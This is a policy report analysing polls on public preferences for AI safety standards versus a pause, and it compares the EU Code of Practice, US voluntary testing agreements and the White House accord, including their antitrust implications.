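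AI also ranks low among political issues, which gives people little reason to work out a firm view. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about, according to Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*, a Semafor article. Half the voters said AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was an organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The last-place result is more credible because the sponsor wants AI higher on the agenda and had no reason to produce it.

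Other polls also find that few voters name AI or technology as a top issue. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. When Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2025) let people name the most important issue in their own words, 33% gave an answer about the economy, and the share who mentioned technology rounded to zero.

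People who rank AI low among issues may still care about it, but care more about prices, healthcare and crime. This would explain how 40% of voters could call federal action on AI extremely urgent in a Fox News poll that asked about AI alone. The low ranking does mean that few people are likely to vote on the issue, and that a campaign with a good slogan could change many people's minds.

Random answers from people without a view would narrow the gap between the two sides, so they couldn't have produced the 45-point lead for standards. The greater danger is that these people all follow the same cue in the question, because "safety measures" sounds sensible and "ban" sounds drastic even to someone who has never thought about either.

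### What people choose after hearing both sides

One remedy is to give people information before they decide. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents a short briefing, then arguments for and against a proposal. Experts from each side of the debate review the material. The program surveyed 1,202 adults this way in July and August 2025, and CISSM has also published some of the results.

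The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the survey questionnaire. The main proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass tests before general use. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would run the tests. Respondents read five arguments for testing and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each was. They then rated the proposal from 0 to 10 before saying whether they favoured it.

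The testing proposal had 79% in favour and 20% against. Support for auditing AI programs already in use was almost the same, at 78%. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the testing result with the Program's 2024 survey, which found 81% in favour.

Majorities found the arguments on both sides convincing, with 77% to 84% convinced by each argument for testing and 59% to 69% by each argument against. One opposing argument, that the industry was already developing its own standards and could move faster than the government, convinced 64%. That means at least 43% of adults found the case for industry standards convincing and still favoured mandatory tests. They would probably be open to standards that draw on what companies know but leave enforcement to officials.

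Only 70% rated the testing proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable". At least 9% therefore favoured the proposal but found it tolerable at best.

Respondents voted only after reading the arguments, so their votes can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. The 2024 survey can't serve as a baseline, because its respondents also read arguments. The result on audits can't serve as one either. That proposal had no arguments of its own, but respondents had just read ten about testing, most of which also apply to audits.

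The briefing was fairly balanced but slightly favoured testing. It compared AI tests to drug trials before the arguments began, and a later argument against testing had to include a rebuttal of that comparison. Several arguments for testing described people who had lost wages or medical cover because of a faulty program, while the arguments against were more abstract. However, the arguments against always came last.

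The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offers a rough comparison. Voters saw one sentence from each side about a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI systems before release, and 71% supported the bill, 13% opposed it and 16% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 85% were in favour, compared with 79% in Maryland, where people had no "unsure" option and read far more of the opposing case. The longer arguments may have lowered support for testing by a few points, or the difference may come from the kinds of AI involved. The two surveys are also not fully independent, because both bought respondents from Cint, a supplier of opt-in panels.

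## Do preferences differ between countries, parties and age groups?

Americans and Britons are more pessimistic about AI than most continental Europeans, but majorities in both places would accept slower development to get effective regulation. Within the United States, Democrats and Republicans want similar safety standards, and younger adults support them less strongly than older adults do. Opinions differ more on whom to trust and on competition with China.

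### Regulation or free development

In late 2025 YouGov asked people in a range of Western countries which mattered more: effective government regulation, even at the price of slower AI development, or the freedom to develop new technology with less regulation of the industry. English, Posthofen and colleagues analysed the answers in a paper that draws on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries. They highlight these results:

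| Country | Effective regulation | Free development | Neither answer | Regulation's share among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

A majority in every country favoured regulation, and the US ranked in the middle. How people feel about AI is a poor guide to whether they want it regulated. Spaniards were among the most positive about AI (37% favourable, 20% unfavourable), yet they chose regulation about as often as Americans, who were much more negative.

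The wording favored regulation by calling it "effective", and YouGov uses an opt-in panel. The question also did not include a pause as an option, so a German who wants a halt and one who wants safety tests would both have chosen regulation. The American preference for rules over no rules seems to hold in other Western countries, but this question does not show whether people there also prefer standards to a temporary ban, as American voters did by 66% to 21%.

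### Restraint or guardrails?

A survey by the polling company Mandate suggests that people in English-speaking countries might want stricter limits on AI than continental Europeans do. The survey covered nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental countries, according to an article on the political website Social Europe. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. The article concludes that English-speaking publics want to restrain a technology they consider harmful, while continental Europeans want guardrails around one they haven't yet judged.

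If that were right, people might prefer standards to a pause in Germany or Italy but not in Britain. However, the article's figures measure how people judge and use AI. The two kinds of demand are the article's interpretation, and American voters' choice of standards over a ban is evidence against that interpretation. People in English-speaking countries may want firmer rules without wanting development to stop.

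The difference in attitudes is real, though, as YouGov found it independently in a survey of nine countries in August 2025. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, 31–36% expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14–27% in the other five countries, all in western Europe. British opinion was still negative in April 2026, when King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over. It found that 48% would rather avoid AI and 24% thought it positive for humanity.

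Many continental Europeans are undecided about AI. In Mandate's survey, 41% to 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about its merits or didn't know. But indecision explains only a little of the difference over regulation. Leaving out everyone who chose neither answer in the YouGov question shrinks the gap between Britain and Germany from 19 points to 15.

Social Europe suggests that Americans are more hostile because they have already experienced some of AI's downsides. In the Mandate survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in the European countries. American votes against data centres are therefore weak evidence of what Europeans want. If Social Europe's explanation is right, European opinion could also quickly become more hostile. In all nine countries in YouGov's August survey, the most common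 expectation was that AI would destroy more jobs than it creates.

Fear that AI will cause human extinction is probably the strongest motive for a halt, but it was uncommon in all nine countries. When asked to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, only 9–16% of people in each country chose AI or robots, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. A question about AI alone would have produced higher figures, as it has in American polls. The survey also took place a year before the Hugging Face attack.

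### Beyond Europe and North America

People on different continents want AI rules to protect fairly similar things. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents picked the three aspects of life that regulation should protect most. Human rights came first in every country. Danes and the Dutch ranked national security above economic well-being, and people in the other four countries did the reverse. Technological innovation also mattered to many people in Japan, South Africa and the United States.

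Of these aspects, national security comes closest to the dangers that a pause on frontier AI is meant to prevent. A pause, or standards that covered only bioweapons and loss of control, would leave out much of what these respondents wanted protected.

The same people rated six statements about regulation. On the whole, they wanted governments to decide when AI is safe, opposed letting companies develop it without government restrictions, and thought only high-risk systems should be regulated. That last view fits targeted standards better than a general slowdown. But agreement bias could have raised support for any statement, and AlgoSoc notes that many respondents were ambivalent.

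There is less evidence from China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, while political ideology made no clear difference. The Chinese result is some evidence that the desire to control AI isn't limited to Western publics. It doesn't show that Chinese people would accept a pause, and even if they would, their government wouldn't have to adopt one.

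Acceptance of AI also differs between countries, possibly for political reasons. Kiss and Rosa-García, in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. The pattern weakened but persisted when they accounted for social and demographic differences between countries. A freer press may report more of AI's failures, or people under authoritarian governments may be reluctant to criticise a technology their leaders promote, but a correlation between countries can't show which explanation is right.

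Trust in regulators also varies by country. In one survey, an average of 54% of people across the countries covered trusted their own government to regulate AI, but the share was 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). People in Singapore would probably be less suspicious than people in the United States of standards their government wrote with companies.

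The choice of government to lead any international effort would also matter. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports a 2025 survey of 25 countries in which people trusted their own country and the European Union more than the United States or China. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. International standards that American officials and companies wrote together would start at a disadvantage.

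### Are older Americans more cautious?

In the United States, concern about AI rose with age in the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute. Among likely voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of those aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64, and 73% of those aged 65 and over.

Policy preferences differed less:

| View | Voters under 35 | All voters |
|---|---|---|
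| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 77% | 84% |
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 74% | 86% |
| Review of the most capable models should be required, not voluntary | 50% | 65% |

The smallest age groups had roughly 200 people. If weighting reduced precision as much for such a group as for the whole sample, its margin of error would be about 9 points. The 32-point gap in concern between the youngest and oldest voters is too large to be due to chance. The lower support for required review is probably real too, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

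Young adults aren't consistently more relaxed about AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Among all adults, the 2026 figure was 39%. This question doesn't measure worry about future risks, since someone may think AI is doing harm now without being especially anxious about what comes later. Poll results also differ on which age group is most pessimistic about jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026 that it was Generation Z, but in Gallup's survey 75% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 79% of all adults.

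Younger voters may doubt required review because of who would carry it out. Balara reports that when Fox News asked in December 2025 who should regulate AI, voters aged 65 and over leaned towards Congress, while younger voters leaned towards the tech industry. This is little evidence that younger voters trust business, since only 20% of adults under 30 told Gallup in 2026 that they had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier.

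### Do Democrats and Republicans want different rules?

Democrats and Republicans barely differ on safety standards. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, while 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans preferred standards to a temporary ban. Holding off on AI smarter than humans until companies can control it had the support of 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans.

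Gaps between the parties vary from poll to poll. In June, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported a formal review process before release. In another poll by the institute, reported in the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, the figures were 76% and 64%. The June sample included about 340 Republicans. Assuming a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 10 points, so both polls are compatible with slightly higher support among Democrats.

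The reason given for a rule seems to matter more to party supporters than how strict it is. Republicans were more supportive of measures with a national-security purpose, such as export controls on AI software and hardware (72%, against 61% of Democrats) and national-security testing of the most capable models (65% against 56%). Democrats were more supportive of government-led safety standards (67%, against 61% of Republicans).

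Stanford HAI reports that in all 50 US states, more people expected federal AI regulation not to go far enough than expected it to go too far. Nationally, the figures were 41% and 27%.

The parties disagree more about the government and companies that would write the rules. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to doubt that the US government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties had roughly similar views of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats have since become much less favourable towards them and Republicans more favourable.

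This is a particular problem for co-development. Democrats want safety standards at least as much as Republicans do, but many of them now distrust both the government and the AI companies that would draft joint standards. They might well reject standards that the Trump administration had negotiated with AI companies, even if they would have supported the same requirements from another source. Democrats' confidence in government fell after the presidency changed hands, so it could recover under a different president, and Republicans' confidence could fall.

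### Does competition with China change people's minds?

Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important for their country to lead the world in AI, but few think it is ahead of China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 43% called US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. Only 12% thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Trump's argument that a slowdown would throw away the American lead may therefore puzzle many people, though those who think China is ahead could also see more reason to hurry.

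Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call the lead in AI extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 and over were more likely to do so than adults under 30 (56% against 26%). The oldest Americans are the most concerned about AI in the AI Policy Institute's survey and the most likely to consider the lead important in Pew's.

Mentioning China doesn't seem to have reduced the overall majority for caution in two Fox News polls, although the rest of the wording changed too. Fox News (2025) found in December that voters preferred careful development to staying ahead of China and other countries by 80% to 19%. In May 2026, when the options didn't mention China, voters put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation by the same margin.

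But the age pattern reversed between December and May. In December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to choose caution. Balara reports that in May, 88% of the oldest voters put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of the youngest. This is probably because older people care more about American leadership. Whether a poll finds older or younger people more cautious may therefore depend on whether its question mentions China.

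Unlike the December question, a 2026 Politico poll included a downside to being careful. It asked people to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China developed it faster, and beating China as quickly as possible, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. Overall, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, when the firm described the downside as American companies becoming less competitive globally, a majority in every party supported stricter rules. Mentioning China may have reduced Republican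 support, or Republican opinion may have changed in the meantime.

In all these questions, respondents weighed competition with China against rules or careful development. A pause would give China more time to catch up or pull ahead than most safety rules would. The argument about China may well therefore weaken support for a pause more than support for rules, but these polls can't show by how much.

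An agreement that included China would meet the objection, but Americans are divided about working with other countries. In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured independence. The gap between the parties was only six points when the AI Policy Institute asked about coordinating with allies on standards, so Republicans may object less to cooperation with friendly governments. But a slowdown without China would not restrain the competitor they worry about most.

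## What happens when regulators and companies write AI standards together?

The European Union brought companies, officials, campaigners and independent experts together to write one set of rules for general-purpose AI, and they finished in a little over nine months. Most of the leading developers signed the rules, and EU officials can now fine developers that break the underlying law. Joint work in the United States has sometimes moved faster, but companies there have kept more control, and no official can enforce what they agreed.

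### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but describes many of those duties only broadly. For instance, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers that could affect society as a whole. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Act counts a model among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code of Practice explains in detail how developers can meet their duties under the Act.

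Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate such codes, as Lacourt of the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. The AI Office organized the process and chose independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs then wrote the text.

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting of the Code. They included model developers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. All of them could comment in working group meetings or in writing. Because the Code was mainly addressed to developers, they also had separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, argued in spring 2025 that these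 workshops gave large technology companies privileged access.

The developers had no veto over the Code. Under the Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the AI Office and a board of EU member states would judge whether it was adequate. If it wasn't ready and adequate by the time the developers' duties began, the Commission could write common rules itself, so developers who disliked the draft couldn't escape regulation by stalling. The deadline also put pressure on officials, who would have had to produce a replacement quickly if the talks had collapsed.

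### What changed between the drafts

| Version | Published | Comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, including Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | none | none |

The chairs gave the comment deadlines in the opening statements of the drafts, including the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A large company can have a legal team respond in two weeks, but a small charity or start-up may have one person reading the draft between other jobs, so giving everyone the same deadline left smaller groups with less chance to influence the text.

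The Commission had planned to finish the Code by May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force, but finished about ten weeks late. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Code arrived only three weeks before the developers' duties began.

The second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was based on feedback from the working groups and the developers' workshops (European Commission, *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). The chairs mainly clarified the first draft, added detail and tried to keep the demands proportionate. The final Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

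More contentiously, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of further risks for developers to consider. Under the second draft, developers of the most powerful models had to assess that risk, along with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Many Europeans would probably have objected to the change, since Danes and the Dutch put human rights first in the AlgoSoc survey.

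It's unclear whether lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have thought that other parts of the AI Act, which cover uses such as hiring, dealt with discrimination better. Either way, a person who supports "joint standards" in a poll can't know which risks will remain in the final text.

### Who signed, and who checks?

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code. They then get less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

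By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Two members of the European Parliament who oversee the Act's implementation welcomed the Code as timely and practical, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

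For the first year, the Commission could not penalise developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate their models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

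The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". He says the office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way.

By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Future of Life Institute). These requests are an early stage of enforcement, and it is too soon to know whether the Commission would remove a leading model from the market.

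The EU may also struggle to check what developers tell it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify such claims, including safety test results.

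The Code leaves important decisions to developers. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and states what level of risk it considers acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. A jointly written standard can therefore let companies set many of their own rules.

### Technical committees and a missed deadline

The AI Act also relies on technical standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. National standards bodies send experts, many of whom work for companies, to a joint committee that tries to reach consensus. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

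The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, its draft standard on quality management became the first for the Act to reach public comment. In November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they needed to comply.

The EU has since agreed to a delay. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

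More than four years will have passed between the Commission's request and the first of these rules taking effect. High-risk software is a different subject from frontier AI, and joint drafting can go faster, as it did for the Code. But the delay matters to anyone who prefers standards to a ban, because companies can keep selling the systems the standards will cover while the committee writes them.

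### Voluntary testing in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods but does not regulate AI companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certification, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI take part. Citing CAISI, it also reports that the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations and has access to unreleased models.

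These agreements give officials knowledge they would otherwise lack, but a developer can withdraw from them. AI CERTs reports that some companies still won't share their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also launched a platform in July 2026 that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Keeping test data away from developers makes it harder for them to train a model to pass.

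Meanwhile, Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that the White House was negotiating standards for the release of advanced models. On 3 August it finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. Rozen (2026) notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

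The public can't judge those tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration did not release the framework after finalising it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let companies prepare for the questions. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing the thresholds that trigger a review. The EU, by contrast, published every draft of its Code.

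The White House accord of September 2026 gave companies the largest role. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

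The accord originally had no deadlines. In October a new federal task force began work and told developers to report incidents, as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. In early December the six companies agreed to these dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
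- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised. But each company will write its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who checks a company against a weak internal standard could truthfully report that it complies.

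| Standards | Who writes them? | Can officials enforce them? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, after comments from companies and others | Only through the law behind the Code | The Commission is questioning developers |
| European technical standards | Committees of experts, many from companies | Only through the law behind the standards | Late, with the high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
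| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI and each developer | No | In use, and voluntary |
| White House accord | Mainly the companies | No | First deadlines on 31 December |

Voluntary standards can also last longer than people expect. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), leading AI companies intended to keep their safety promises to the Biden administration until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the new accord as another stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked.

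### What do companies contribute?

The best argument for involving companies is that they know things regulators don't. A developer sees how its model behaves in training, which safeguards failed and how much a test would cost. A unit of 36 people can't reproduce all of the developer's work. Officials who write a standard without this knowledge may require a test that is too easy to pass or impossible to run.

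However, regulators can obtain information without letting companies shape the rules. The Commission can now demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself. Such powers might have helped in July 2026. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. A legal duty to report incidents can require the prompt disclosure the EU needed.

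Involving companies does not reliably speed up the work. Companies took part in both European processes, yet the Code took months and the technical standards have taken years. The Code had a small group of drafters who could settle disagreements, and the Commission was ready to step in if they failed, whereas the technical committee needs broad agreement. The American accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, but it was a short statement of principles that left the detailed standards for later.

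Companies that help write a rule may be more likely to follow it, because they are likely to understand it and may find it harder to call unreasonable. Most of the leading developers signed the Code, but the promise of less paperwork and the threat of fines also gave them reasons to sign. Meta had access to the same process and still refused. RAND studied nuclear power, chemicals and health care for lessons on AI security, and all three have systems for enforcing security standards. If enforcement is what makes companies comply, they will follow a voluntary agreement only as long as it suits them.

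Some people still see value in self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open. A legislature may need years to respond when the technology changes. Companies can revise a voluntary standard right away, but they can also weaken it just as quickly.

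### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Officials may hear from companies every week and from the public twice a year, depend on companies for data, or hope to work for them later. As a result, they can come to see the industry's problems as the main ones a rule should solve.

An American dispute over electrical pipes shows how companies can take over a standard more openly. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, wrote an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. In 1980 it was due to vote on allowing plastic conduit in buildings. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel company behind the plan was not immune from antitrust law.

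Such a takeover would have been harder in the EU's process, where the chairs weighed comments and a large group of participants couldn't outvote them. Independent drafting still leaves room for subtler influence. The developers' workshops gave companies more time with the chairs than other participants had, and the third draft dropped a duty that civil society groups wanted. Meta thought the final text too strict, but this is weak evidence against capture, because a company may complain about any rule in the hope of softening the next one.

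The accord is more open to criticism because its principles came from the companies, which will also write the detailed standards and hire their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI based on faith in institutions rather than verifiable evidence. Publishing the companies' standards and the auditors' findings would partly answer this objection.

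Joint standards can also shut out smaller firms. A large developer can afford a compliance department, so it may accept or even welcome a costly rule that would keep new competitors out. For this reason, the Code's drafters tried to keep its demands proportionate, and its strictest chapter applies only to the most powerful models. Smaller companies also had a formal way to take part in the drafting, whereas the accord came out of a meeting between the White House and some of the richest companies in the world.

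The EU has since given outsiders a permanent role in advising on the Act. Uuk reports that its AI Act Advisory Forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026, one from a digital rights group and the other from a Portuguese AI analytics company. The forum can only advise, but its members can raise objections after a code is finished, when most of the original participants have gone back to other work.

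Of these arrangements, the EU's Code comes closest to what Americans support in polls, because a public body convened the process, independent experts wrote the text, and companies contributed without having the final say.

### Can companies legally agree to slow down?

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break US antitrust law, even if they do it for safety. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that customers will get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

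The plaintiffs say that the agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also cite the July statement in which AI company employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies could reply that their executives praised a proposal in public but did not agree to carry it out. None of the four companies had responded to the Associated Press by the day after the filing.

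Amodei had foreseen the problem in his essay, where he suggested that the government mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The two positions are compatible if the early work consists of sharing safety methods, but an agreement to limit the pace of progress carries more legal risk.

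Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society defended its rule against engineers competing on price by telling the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is beneficial and leaves exceptions to Congress. AI developers who argued that competition itself makes AI dangerous would face a similar difficulty.

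Joint standards are usually legally safer for companies than a joint slowdown. If developers agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, they can still compete to build the best model that passes, whereas a limit on the speed of progress restricts what customers pay for. A standard could also cause legal trouble, particularly if large companies designed it to exclude a rival, as in the conduit case. The law still gives companies a reason to prefer joint standards to a joint pause, whichever the public would choose.

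The government's role changes the risk in several ways:

| What happens | Likely effect on antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Companies ask Congress for a slowdown or a safety law | Little risk, because the law generally protects lobbying |
| Companies obey a binding rule | Low risk, because the government made the decision |
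| Companies sign a voluntary agreement that officials support | Some risk, depending on what they agree to |
| Companies agree privately to limit progress | High risk |

Official support may not protect a voluntary agreement from antitrust law. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had acted together to raise petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled that this approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorised it. Trump's support for the White House accord would therefore probably not protect an agreement on the pace of AI development. The measures actually in the accord, such as audits and internal controls, are much less likely to raise antitrust concerns.

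A waiver from the Justice Department would also have limits. The department could promise not to prosecute, but customers can bring their own antitrust suits, as these subscribers did. Blocking such suits would probably take an act of Congress.

The plaintiffs are suing over an agreement between companies to slow AI development, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which would cover Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Congress could remove most of the legal problem by setting the safety requirements itself, including any limit on pace, after hearing what the companies know.

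## How should these preferences shape a regulator's consultation?

A regulator can use surveys to learn what people want AI rules to protect, how much delay they would accept and whom they trust to test the models. It needs engineers and security experts to work out which tests would catch a dangerous model. Open calls for comment are useful for collecting technical objections, but the people who answer them are not a representative sample of the public.

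### Should regulators listen to polls at all?

Some people think regulators should follow the law and expert advice, and leave it to elected politicians to respond to public opinion. American law leans that way. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, many federal agencies must announce a proposed rule, take comments on it and respond to all the significant ones. Comments count for their arguments, so one engineer who finds a flaw in a test should matter more than thousands of people who just dislike the rule. Polls are also an unreliable basis for a rule that has to last, because the answers depend so much on how the questions are worded.

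This view is right about technical questions. A poll can show that most people want models tested before release, but not whether a test for bioweapons knowledge works or how many failures should block a release.

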